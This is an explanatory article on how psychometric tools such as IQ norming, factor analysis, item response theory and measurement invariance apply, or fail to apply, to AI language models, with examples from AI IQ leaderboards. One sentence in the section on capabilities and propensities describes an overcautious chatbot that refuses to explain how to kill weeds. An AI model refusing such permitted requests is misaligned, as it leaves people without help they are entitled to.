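# How to describe the abilities and dispositions of AI systems without IQ scores or psychiatric labels

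## What a test score means and what is being tested

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures traits nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability, extraversion or depression. It uses tests and questionnaires, along with statistics that relate people's answers to those traits. Psychologists spent more than a century developing these tools for people. In the 2020s, researchers and companies began giving them to AI systems, mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results alongside the distribution of human scores. Others gave language models intelligence tests, personality inventories and questionnaires about psychopathy. Results like these led to the now familiar descriptions of models as anxious or as having an IQ of 130.

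*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares using human tests on AI systems to strapping a heart-rate monitor onto a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. The comparison is a little unfair, since a language model does answer the test questions. Whether its score means anything depends on how psychologists derive such scores and on what exactly took the test.

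### How an IQ comes about

IQ was originally a quotient, calculated by dividing a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who could do what eight-year-olds usually do had an IQ of 133. Modern tests no longer use this division. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes the current edition of the most popular adult test, the WAIS-5, published in August 2024. The WAIS-5's overall score combines seven subtests, in which people define words, explain what two things have in common, copy patterns with blocks, complete visual sequences, balance pictured scales, put digits in order and match symbols under a time limit.

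A count of right answers means little by itself. To give it meaning, the publisher tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, in proportions that closely matched the US census for age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. An examiner then looks up where a new test-taker ranks among people of the same age, and a table turns that rank into a point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. (In practice the publisher does this for each subtest and then again for their sum.) Psychologists call this step norming. As a formula:

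IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean that corresponds to the rank. Someone who outscores 84% of their age group sits one standard deviation up and has an IQ of 115. Outscoring about 98% gives 130.

An IQ therefore describes how a person performed relative to a reference group, and the same performance can earn a different score when the group changes. Americans' raw performance rose for most of the last century by about three IQ points per decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so a test with old norms gives people today scores that are too high. Winter and colleagues put the recent rise at only 1.2 points per decade, and they show why the difference matters with a man on death row whom they call Jerome D. In 2024 he scored 80 on a test whose norms were sixteen and a half years old. The customary correction of three points per decade lowers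 that to 75, which in his state is low enough to support a diagnosis of intellectual disability and so to rule out execution. The newer correction of 1.2 points per decade gives 78, which is too high to support the diagnosis.

A test score also depends on the age group used for comparison. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) scored adults of all ages on the norms for people aged 25 to 34. People aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8 on those norms, although their average on the norms for their own age is 100 by definition.

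### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. When 201 people took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.93, which is very good. But reliability is easy to achieve, and it doesn't show that a test measures intelligence. A tape measure around the skull gives nearly the same reading every day. Francis Galton, who opened the first mental testing centre in 1882, hoped that head size would track intelligence, but he eventually gave up looking for a link.

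A test is valid when evidence supports reading its result as a measure of the intended trait, which psychologists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains the classic kind of evidence with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare AI models. If two mathematics benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, a model that does well on one should do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. The two should also correlate more closely with each other than either does with a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there are no grounds for naming a separate mathematical ability.

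The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a more demanding definition of validity in 2004, which Sühr and colleagues adopted. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Correlations alone cannot show this, and establishing it can take decades. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and experimenters were still separating the two in the 1990s.

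There is extensive evidence that human IQ tests are valid. The ageing study by Winter and colleagues lists three main kinds: the parts of the test correlate, statistical analysis groups them as theory predicts, and scores change with age in an orderly way. The last has no obvious counterpart in a language model, which does not age. For AI, researchers disagree even about the constructs being tested. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), there was almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for a machine. The participants worried about the jingle fallacy, the psychometric term for treating two different things as one because they share a name.

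### From correlated answers to an unseen trait

How does anyone get from a pile of answers to a trait that never appears in the data? The standard method is factor analysis. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils with good marks in one school subject tended to have good marks in the others, and he supposed that one general ability lay behind them all. Kearns gives the modern form of the idea:

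x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one test-taker's scores, f is a much shorter list of unseen traits (the factors), and e is error. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor.

If there is only one factor and every score is on the same standardised scale, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if vocabulary and visual puzzles correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and digit ordering at 0.48, and puzzles and digit ordering at 0.42, the only positive loadings that fit are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for digit ordering. This fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can nearly always be found to match three correlations. Seven tests have 21 correlations but only seven loadings, so a one-factor model can fit them badly. When the model fits and the factor accounts for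 much of the variation across many different tests, psychologists call it a general factor.

Factor analysis has two limits that matter for machines. It relies on differences between test-takers, so its results describe the population tested and may not hold in another. A factor also may not be the trait its discoverer had in mind. Kearns warns that a factor extracted from language models can simply be a proxy for their size.

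### The two-parameter item response model

Item response theory goes down to single questions, or items. Its workhorse is the two-parameter model:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ (theta) stands for the test-taker's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance rises around that point.

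If an item has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2, an average test-taker (θ = 0) answers correctly with probability σ(−2), or 12%. The probability is 50% at θ = 1 and 88% at θ = 2, so a right answer is about seven times as likely from the test-taker at θ = 2 as from the average one. If the discrimination is 0.5 and the difficulty stays the same, the three probabilities become 38%, 50% and 62%. A right answer is then only 1.6 times as likely from the stronger test-taker, which makes it much weaker evidence of ability.

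A computer estimates all these numbers together from a table of who got which item right. It can then estimate a new test-taker's ability from any reasonable subset of the items, so two test-takers need not answer the same questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used the model this way for AI and also found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answers in the key. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the model to eight benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each, which is a good reason to distrust a plain percentage of right answers.

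The estimates can be fragile, though, because an item's parameters depend partly on which models took the test. The same study split its AI models into two halves and fitted each separately. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept on average only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised the figure to 68%.

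### Measurement invariance

What if the test-takers come from different groups? Comparing their scores requires measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues take from a 1993 definition by the psychometrician William Meredith. Write X for the answers, θ for the trait, g for the group and F for the distribution of answers. Then

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ) for every level of θ and every group g.

In other words, among test-takers with the same level of the trait, knowing a person's group does not improve a prediction of their answers. In the two-parameter model, this means each item has the same a and b in every group.

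A vocabulary test might ask what it means to table a proposal. In the United States it means to set the proposal aside, while in Britain it means to put it forward for discussion. Suppose an American publisher marks "set aside" as correct, and the item has discrimination a = 2 in both countries but difficulty b = 0 for Americans and b = 2 for the British. An American and a Briton with equally good vocabularies, both at ability θ = 1, then have 88% and 12% chances of being marked correct. A test full of such items would underestimate British test-takers' vocabularies.

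Groups can also answer an item differently even when they understand it the same way. *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale* reviews a common questionnaire on which people report how often they had various symptoms. The item "I had crying spells" worked very differently for men and women. At high levels of depression, women chose higher answers than equally depressed men did. *State of the psychometric methods* reports the same pattern for crying items in another set of questions, and the experts consulted for it recommended setting those items aside.

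Invariance is weak even between versions of one AI benchmark. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of the same questions. Under the two-parameter model, the items' order of difficulty carried over only moderately, with average rank correlations of 0.48 for a set of school mathematics problems and 0.47 for a broad knowledge exam, and their discrimination was even less stable.

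The gap can be wider between people and machines. Sühr and colleagues examined a questionnaire item about being inventive, meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. The comparison is limited because the human variation lies between people, while GPT-4's lies between repeated runs of a single model. One person who answered the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. But an earlier study by members of the same team varied the character the model was told to play, and invariance failed there too.

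Some specialists in cross-national surveys think researchers put too much weight on invariance. They consider a score worth using if it predicts other things it ought to predict, even if it fails tests of invariance. Defenders of invariance testing reply that comparing predictions across groups already assumes the scores are comparable. The specialists' objection has some force for AI, because a score can help forecast what a model will do without measuring any human trait. But accurate forecasts do not show that a model and a person who both score 130 have the same amount of the same thing.

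### What a system can do and what it tends to do

On the two-parameter curve, a higher θ always means a better chance of success, as long as a is positive. This suits a capability, meaning what a system can do, because being better at arithmetic never makes a sum harder. It doesn't suit a propensity, meaning what a system tends to do, because both too much and too little can cause failure. For example, a chatbot with too little caution explains how to make a nerve agent, and one with too much refuses to explain how to kill weeds. A test made up only of harmful requests doesn't detect excessive caution, because a chatbot that refuses everything gets full marks.

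A model's propensities can also distort its score on a capability test, because the test measures capability only if the model is trying. If the model declines to answer, or answers carelessly because the prompt casts it as a careless student, its low score reflects a propensity, and its capability remains unknown.

### What sat the test?

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Much of that text records people arguing, calculating and remembering, so, as Kearns points out, a network that gets better at predicting it also gets better at modelling the products of human thought. At this stage, the model can continue a text in almost any voice. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and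 ratings of its replies, until it usually answers as a helpful assistant, a character called its persona. A prompt, the text given to the model, can change that persona. The software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

When a newspaper reports that a model has taken an IQ test, it is unclear what took the test. The simplest candidate is the weights, which stay fixed after training and are the same in every copy. But weights produce answers only when given a prompt, and the wording of the prompt affects the answers. Perhaps, then, the test-taker is the model together with its prompt. That is definite and repeatable, but it means every new sentence of instructions creates a new test-taker with its own score.

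A personality questionnaire seems to test the persona, since it is the assistant character who "agrees a little" that it is inventive. But one set of weights can produce thousands of characters, and a persona can drift over a long conversation. The last candidate for what is being tested is the whole system, which is what customers use. It includes the harness, the software that supplies the model with instructions, tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. The system's score therefore depends partly on the harness, and changing the harness alone can change a model's result on puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI-3.

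What to test depends on the purpose. A hospital buying a system should test the whole system, while a researcher studying the effect of a change in training should hold the prompt and the harness fixed and vary the weights. It is a mistake to test one thing and report on another, such as prompting a model to play a nervous character and then reporting that the model is anxious. Sühr and colleagues find no consensus on what is being tested. Some researchers treat a model as an individual, some treat its many possible answers as a population, and some generate a population of personas by prompting.

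Norming raises the problem again, because ranking a model requires a population to compare it with. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were adaptations of a few originals, so the list counted the same model families repeatedly. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes far faster than any human population.

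A psychologist giving the WAIS-5 knows that one person is being tested. The same person defines the words and arranges the blocks, then goes home with the same memory and much the same character. Someone who fakes a bad result is still that same person. The examiner allows no phone, dictionary or helper, which settles the question that a harness raises for an AI system. When the publisher reports a sample of 2,020, readers know that this means 2,020 people.

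## Giving IQ tests to AI systems

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that scored close to the human average on a range of IQ tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project at Monash University in Australia and took a quarter of a semester's work. The program searched each question for keywords. If it found "what" or "which" together with "number" or "series", it tried a short list of rules, checking whether each number was the previous one plus a constant, the previous one times a constant, or the sum of the previous two. A second routine handled questions such as "wi..nt", which ask for letters that end one word and begin another. It tried entries from a list of 25,143 words until it found letters that fit, such as "de" for "wide" and "dent".

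Sanghi and Dowe's program had few abilities. It had no routine for picture puzzles, odd-one-out questions or compass directions. When it could not attempt a question with n options, Sanghi and Dowe credited it with 1/n of a point, the average result of guessing. It still averaged an IQ score of 96.27 over twelve tests.

The overall average makes the program look a bit better than it should. Eight of the twelve tests came from one author, the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged 105.5 on those. On the other four it averaged 77.8, with a low of 59. Someone also had to retype most of the questions first, turning "wi..nt" into "2-wi-nt". A person with the program's score on Eysenck's tests could be described as about as intelligent as an average adult, but nobody would describe the program that way.

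### The reply to Detterman's challenge

In 2011, Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to take a new set of intelligence tests that he and colleagues would write. Watson would then get a real IQ. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that the Perl program had already shown what was wrong with the idea.

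Detterman's team could surely have found questions that the program would fail, but they would have been selecting questions for being hard for machines. Websites use the same method to choose the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human. Each year, programmers would improve their programs and the team would choose harder questions. Such a test would separate people from current machines without necessarily measuring intelligence.

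Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argued that machines have no population to norm a test on. They called the notion of an average machine ridiculous, because a programmer can make a machine do almost anything. The usual way of finding an item's difficulty also fails without a population, because someone can write a program that solves the hard items and misses the easy ones.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought testers could not make IQ tests suitable for AI systems by keeping only the items that best reflect general intelligence in people. A student's program could complete series, a task that depends heavily on the general intelligence factor in humans, while the machines of 2012 struggled to read distorted letters, which people do without thinking.

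They still thought IQ tests were a better guide for AI than chess or quiz shows. As a remedy, they preferred to calculate each question's difficulty instead of estimating it from test-takers' results. Hernández-Orallo had built such a test in the 1990s, rating each series by roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that could generate it. People's results on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores. The Perl program later took the test and did slightly better than the people. Calculating difficulty removes the need for a norm group, but it does not stop a narrow program from doing well.

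### Mensa puzzles for chatbots

People now routinely give IQ tests to language models. The best-known scores come from TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott. It uses an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing.

GPT-4 often misread the images when Lott first gave it the puzzles, so for *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) Lott described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, for an IQ of 85. Later that year OpenAI's o1 got 25 right, which put it ahead of nine people in ten, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. That is an IQ of about 119, so the twelve extra answers added nearly three IQ points each.

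Lott also wrote a private test and kept its questions off the internet. In July 2026, versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on it, the first models to pass 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable had the next highest score, 130. Scores on the public test are higher, though reports conflict. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 according to VentureBeat and 150 according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*.

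### How the AI IQ site gets its numbers

AI IQ is a website that the entrepreneur Ryan Shea launched in 2026. It gives IQs to more than 50 models without giving any of them an IQ test. As VentureBeat explains, the site takes results from 12 existing benchmarks and sorts them into four groups: abstract puzzles, mathematics, programming and academic questions. A curve for each benchmark converts the raw score into an "implied IQ", and the site averages the four groups:

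IQ = ¼ (IQ_abstract + IQ_mathematics + IQ_programming + IQ_academic)

Shea calibrated the curves by hand. Benchmarks that are easy or whose answers may have leaked have lower ceilings, so they cannot raise a model far up the scale. A model needs results in at least two of the four groups, and the site fills gaps with deliberately low estimates.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the site's highest IQ score, about 136. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had 132, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 131, and GPT-4-turbo, from October 2023, had 75. The site also publishes an "EQ" score for emotional intelligence. Half of that score comes from a benchmark on which Claude, an Anthropic model, grades the answers. To offset any favouritism, the site subtracts 200 points from Anthropic models' ratings on that benchmark before converting them, but Opus 4.7 still came first.

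AI IQ converts benchmark scores to IQs using Shea's judgement instead of the norm group used for an ordinary IQ test. The site shows the shape of each curve but does not publish the data or exact formulas, so outsiders cannot check why a given score on a programming benchmark should equal an IQ of 130 rather than 115. The two sites also give different scores for the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 131 on AI IQ and 141 on the public Mensa test.

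### Eighteen models and a test from 1996

Sherif Abdelkarim, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and four co-authors gave 18 models a test designed as an IQ test from the start. The self-scoring suite, first published in 1996, has 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual questions. The researchers set the randomness of the models' answers to the minimum. Their study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*, and Petrova (2026) reports the results in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*.

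The smallest models, with about seven billion weights, scored between 89 and 110, and the largest scored between 111 and 131. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text and about 103 on pictures. Every model scored zero on a section that involved counting particular shapes inside a larger overlapping figure. No model got more than 20% of the missing-number questions right.

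These figures describe an early generation of systems. GPT-4 and Bing Chat, which was also in the study, both date from 2023. In TrackingAI's July 2026 results, the version of GPT-5.6 that reads images scored 136, the same as the text version, so the gap between words and pictures had closed on that kind of puzzle.

### Leaked questions

Some of the internet text that models train on discusses the answers to public tests. If a model has seen a puzzle with its solution, it can answer correctly without working anything out. Researchers call this contamination. Lott's private test is one way to look for it. The scores below are from April 2025, as reported in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.

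| Model | Public test | Private test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro (text) | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |

Every model did better on the public test than on the private one. The public questions may have leaked into the training data, or the private test may be harder. If the private test were equally harder for every model, the gaps between the two scores should be similar, but they range from 9 to 31 points. Jaš and Gams, in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, add that older models do relatively well on the public test while recent ones dominate the private test, and they suggest contamination as one explanation. To distinguish a leak from a harder test, someone would have to give both tests to the same group of people.

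Contamination cannot explain everything, since o1 kept its lead when Lott first tried it on new questions. It is also an unlikely explanation for the rise in the top private score from 116 to 136 in fifteen months. But a developer can train a model on thousands of similar grids without ever seeing Lott's. The model then gets better at grids, and its "IQ" goes up whether or not it has improved at anything else.

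### The same puzzle in another form

The 2003 program needed a question written as "2-wi-nt" and would have failed on "wi..nt". Modern models are far less sensitive to format, but the form of a question still affects their scores. In April 2025, o1 Pro scored 122 on the Mensa puzzles when they were given in words and 86 when they were given as images. That 36-point gap is larger than the gap between an average person's score and the cutoff for the top 1%.

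Of the two scores, 86 has the better claim to be the system's IQ, because the norms come from people who looked at pictures. Someone who describes a grid in words has already decided which features matter, and noticing those features is part of what the puzzle tests. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe left out picture questions because they worried that a symbolic description might help the program too much. A fair norm for the verbal version would need a sample of people who heard the puzzles described and never saw them.

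Instructions also affect scores. Abdelkarim's team tested three modes of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored as high as 132 on IQ, and the balanced mode did worst. The team also had one model criticise another's answers before the other tried again. A small model improved when a large one criticised it, but a large model got worse with a small critic, abandoning correct answers. As with the harness, this makes it hard to say what the IQ score describes.

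Sühr and colleagues note that the order of the answer options can change results on a well-known multiple-choice benchmark. Consistency was still a concern in November 2026, when Google DeepMind launched a benchmark to test it. The benchmark uses simple questions to check whether models answer the same way when asked again or asked slightly differently (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

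### Uneven abilities under one total

People who do well on one IQ subtest tend to do well on the others, so someone with an IQ of 125 can probably count overlapping shapes at least passably. The same guess would have been wrong for every model in Abdelkarim's study.

The 2003 program did best on number series, but two decades later, models that could discuss Shakespeare failed at least four in five of the missing-number questions. In *Scientific American*'s 2023 article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, ChatGPT reached the maximum score on two verbal subtests, one of them a test of general knowledge. It had no overall score to compare with a person's because a program that only reads and writes text cannot arrange blocks.

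Averaging hides such gaps. On AI IQ's formula, a model that scores 160 in two groups and 110 in the other two gets 135, the same as a model that scores 135 in all four. Someone buying a model for programming should care a great deal which of the two they get. A critic quoted by VentureBeat pointed out that GPT-5.5, then ranked first on the site, still failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that excellent results on an IQ test do not justify assuming broad ability beyond it. Finding out whether machine abilities rise and fall together enough to justify any single total requires measuring correlations among benchmarks across many models.

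### Where the norms run out

Suppose that none of this were a problem, and a model took a fresh, well-made test under the same conditions as people. Its IQ would still stop meaning anything once the model was good enough. Since an IQ is a rank, each score corresponds to a share of the population:

P(IQ above q) = 1 − Φ((q − 100) / 15)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The formula gives these frequencies:

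| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | About one person in |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 31,600 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 billion |
| 202 | 6.8 | 190 billion |

The WAIS-5's norms come from a sample of 2,020 people, of whom about 46 should have an IQ above 130 and two or three above 145. The expected number above 160 is 0.06, so the publisher would need a sample about fifteen times as large to expect one. Scores that high depend on the assumed shape of the IQ distribution, with hardly anyone in the sample to check it against. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* puts the limit of reliable scores on Wechsler tests, the family that includes the WAIS-5, at about 155.

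On the normal curve used to score IQ, about eight people alive today would be expected to score above 190. By a common estimate, about 117 billion humans have ever been born, and fewer than one of them would be expected to score above 202. A machine that outperformed every human in history would therefore have an IQ of roughly 200, and a second machine a thousand times better would have the same rank and so the same IQ.

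The philosopher Nick Bostrom made fun of such numbers in *Superintelligence* (2014). Even if we somehow knew that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would have no idea what it could actually do. That score is about 424 standard deviations above the mean, and the odds against a person reaching it are a number with nearly 39,000 digits, so no group of people could be large enough to give it a meaning. The old quotient of mental age to actual age doesn't help either, because a ten-year-old would need a mental age of 645 to get that score.

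Bostrom added that such an AI might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult. It might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve test questions very well and do little else. The Perl program was a small example of this.

Forecasts of AI's IQ have the same problem. Jaš and Gams drew a straight line through the top public scores from May 2024 to September 2025 and projected an IQ of 170 by September 2026. But the test has only 35 questions. o1 scored about 120 with 25 right answers, and at three points a question, the other 10 would add about 30 points. A perfect paper should therefore earn roughly 150, which is 20 points below the projection.

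Low IQ scores describe AI systems no better than high ones. AI IQ gives GPT-4-turbo a score of 75, the same as the corrected score that would have spared Jerome D. from execution. But GPT-4-turbo could write working software and summarise a contract in French, so its score does not measure what Jerome D.'s does.

### The ontological error

Sühr and colleagues call it an ontological error to treat a machine's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait, unless someone has first shown that the test measures that trait in machines. They think this is a more basic mistake than using bad norms.

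The argument against giving IQ tests to AI systems starts from how psychologists build a test. They pick an area of behaviour, propose traits that might explain it, and write questions for a particular population. They then try the questions on a sample, drop the ones that don't work, and repeat. An individual's score is meaningful only after this process, and only if that person belongs to the population the test was built for. Giving the finished test to a language model skips the earlier steps and goes straight to scoring.

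Giving human IQ tests to AI systems can go wrong in two ways. First, the questions may relate to the trait differently in machines, just as an American vocabulary question about "tabling" a proposal does for British test-takers, who use the word in the opposite sense. Researchers could discover this by repeating the statistical work on AI models. Second, the trait itself may not apply to machines, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives. Better statistics would not fix that, and researchers would need to define new traits.

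Sühr and colleagues also complain that most studies don't test the claim of machine intelligence in a way that could show it to be false. They imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, this agreement doesn't show that IntelliBench does. All of them might be measuring how much computing power went into training.

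As an example of the harm, they cite AI's much-publicised results on the bar exam and three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. Nothing shows that the lawyers trusted the AI because of its exam results, which weakens the example. It still illustrates the gap. Examiners never needed to test for invented precedents, because people who pass the bar exam rarely invent them.

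The team's own measurements concern personality questionnaires. They did not fit an IQ test to people and machines side by side, so their case about IQ rests mainly on the burden of proof. Abdelkarim's results fill part of the gap, because they suggest that measurement invariance fails for IQ tests too. One would not expect a person with an IQ of 125 on text to get no right answers on overlapping shapes.

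The argument does not show that machines lack intelligence, and Sühr and colleagues do not claim that it does. Someone who thinks intelligence is just the ability to solve problems may wonder why a machine's inner workings should matter. They matter less if a machine's scores predict the same things as a person's. In people, IQ helps predict school marks and performance at work. Researchers have to establish each such prediction again for machines.

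### Ranking models by IQ

Defenders of these scores can give up the claim about human traits and still make the more modest claim that the numbers are easy to understand and rank models usefully. A technology commentator quoted by VentureBeat found AI IQ's charts much easier to follow than "another giant leaderboard table". VentureBeat acknowledges the site's faults but considers dozens of incompatible tables from AI companies worse. The site also plots IQ against cost, which is useful to buyers. On a standard task, models with IQs between 112 and 120 cost roughly $1 to $5, while GPT-5.5 cost over $30.

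There is evidence that AI models can keep their ranking on a test even when their scores change. Sühr and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks from scratch. The models' accuracy changed considerably, but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues agree that this is a good reason to keep benchmarks, but point out that a stable order depends on the models having trained on the same data. That is not true of chatbots from rival companies, let alone of a chatbot and a person. In some other experiments, results on the old and new test sets were unrelated or even reversed.

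Even a perfectly stable ranking of AI systems would not justify using the IQ scale. A system with 25 right answers on the Mensa puzzles ranks above one with 13, whether or not their scores are converted to IQs. The conversion adds only a comparison with people, and that comparison lacks support.

On AI IQ, the conversion can change how models rank. Suppose one model has implied IQs of 150, 120, 120 and 130, averaging 130, and another has 130, 130, 130 and 126, averaging 129. If Shea flattened the top of the first curve so that 150 became 140, the first model's average would drop to 127.5, below the second's, though neither model had changed.

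A small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Three points on the public test amount to about one puzzle, and although TrackingAI averages each model's last seven attempts, CryptoSlate found no margin of error alongside the scores in April 2025. But the gap between GPT-4o's 64 on the private test in 2025 and GPT-5.6's 136 in 2026 is too large to be luck, and it is good evidence that models became much better at this kind of puzzle.

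A buyer usually wants to know whether the best model is good enough for the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The two models in the title led Epoch's capability index at the time, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees.

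## Whether AI test scores share a general factor

The best argument for giving an AI system a single score is that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks (it also gives the number as 15) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, typically correlated at 0.79, and benchmarks from different categories at 0.68. A model's rank on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a programming benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

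Scores on different tests correlate less strongly in people than in AI models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Correlations of this kind led Spearman to propose a general intelligence. If they were enough to justify an IQ, the case for giving one to AI models would be stronger than the case for people.

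### From correlations to a single component

Principal component analysis is a common way to summarise such scores. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from one model to the next. Suppose that three tests all correlate with each other at r, and that a researcher rescales each to have a variance of 1, for a total of 3. The best sum then gives all three tests the same weight, and its variance is 1 + 2r. So

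share of the first component = (1 + 2r) / 3

If three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8, the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. At 0.3 it accounts for 53%, compared with 33% for three uncorrelated tests. The share also depends on the number of tests. With p tests it is (1 + (p − 1)r) / p, where r is the correlation between each pair, so for ten tests that correlate at 0.3 it is only 37%.

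Factor analysis gives lower percentages than principal component analysis for the same data, because it excludes each test's own error, while a principal component includes some of it. If three tests all correlate with each other at r, each has a loading of √r on a single factor, so the factor accounts for a share r of the variance. The factor accounts for 80% of the variance when the first principal component accounts for 87%, and 30% when the component accounts for 53%. Studies of AI use both methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

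Researchers also need to decide how many components are real. In parallel analysis, they generate random data with the same number of models and tests, and keep only the components that are larger than those chance would usually produce.

### One factor or three?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) concluded that language models have three broad abilities. The study analysed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A comprehension factor, strongest in tasks such as summarising news articles, accounted for 33% of the variance. A language modelling factor, which mostly reflected how well a model predicts the next word, accounted for 31%, and a reasoning factor accounted for 17%.

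The analysis had nearly as many tasks as AI models, and the three-factor model fitted poorly. It scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, where psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, sorted the tasks into similar groups. But three of the four main tasks behind the language modelling factor share a scoring method, which may partly explain why they group together.

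The three factors correlate with each other (0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning), so they don't rule out a general factor. Applied to these correlations, Spearman's method gives loadings on a common factor of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. But three correlations are too few to test a one-factor model, so they show only that a general factor is possible.

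Ilić and Gignac had far more models. They began with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Their planned statistical model, with one factor for each ability, failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor also fitted badly. The one that worked had a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor behind the reading and knowledge tests, but they also had to let three pairs of similar tests share some variation that the factors didn't explain.

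In that model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. But the tests were rather similar. Nine of the 12 came from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, and the three measures of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The tests were also long, with a median of 300 questions, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations. The average correlation was 0.63 among the six shortest tests, compared with 0.73 among all 12.

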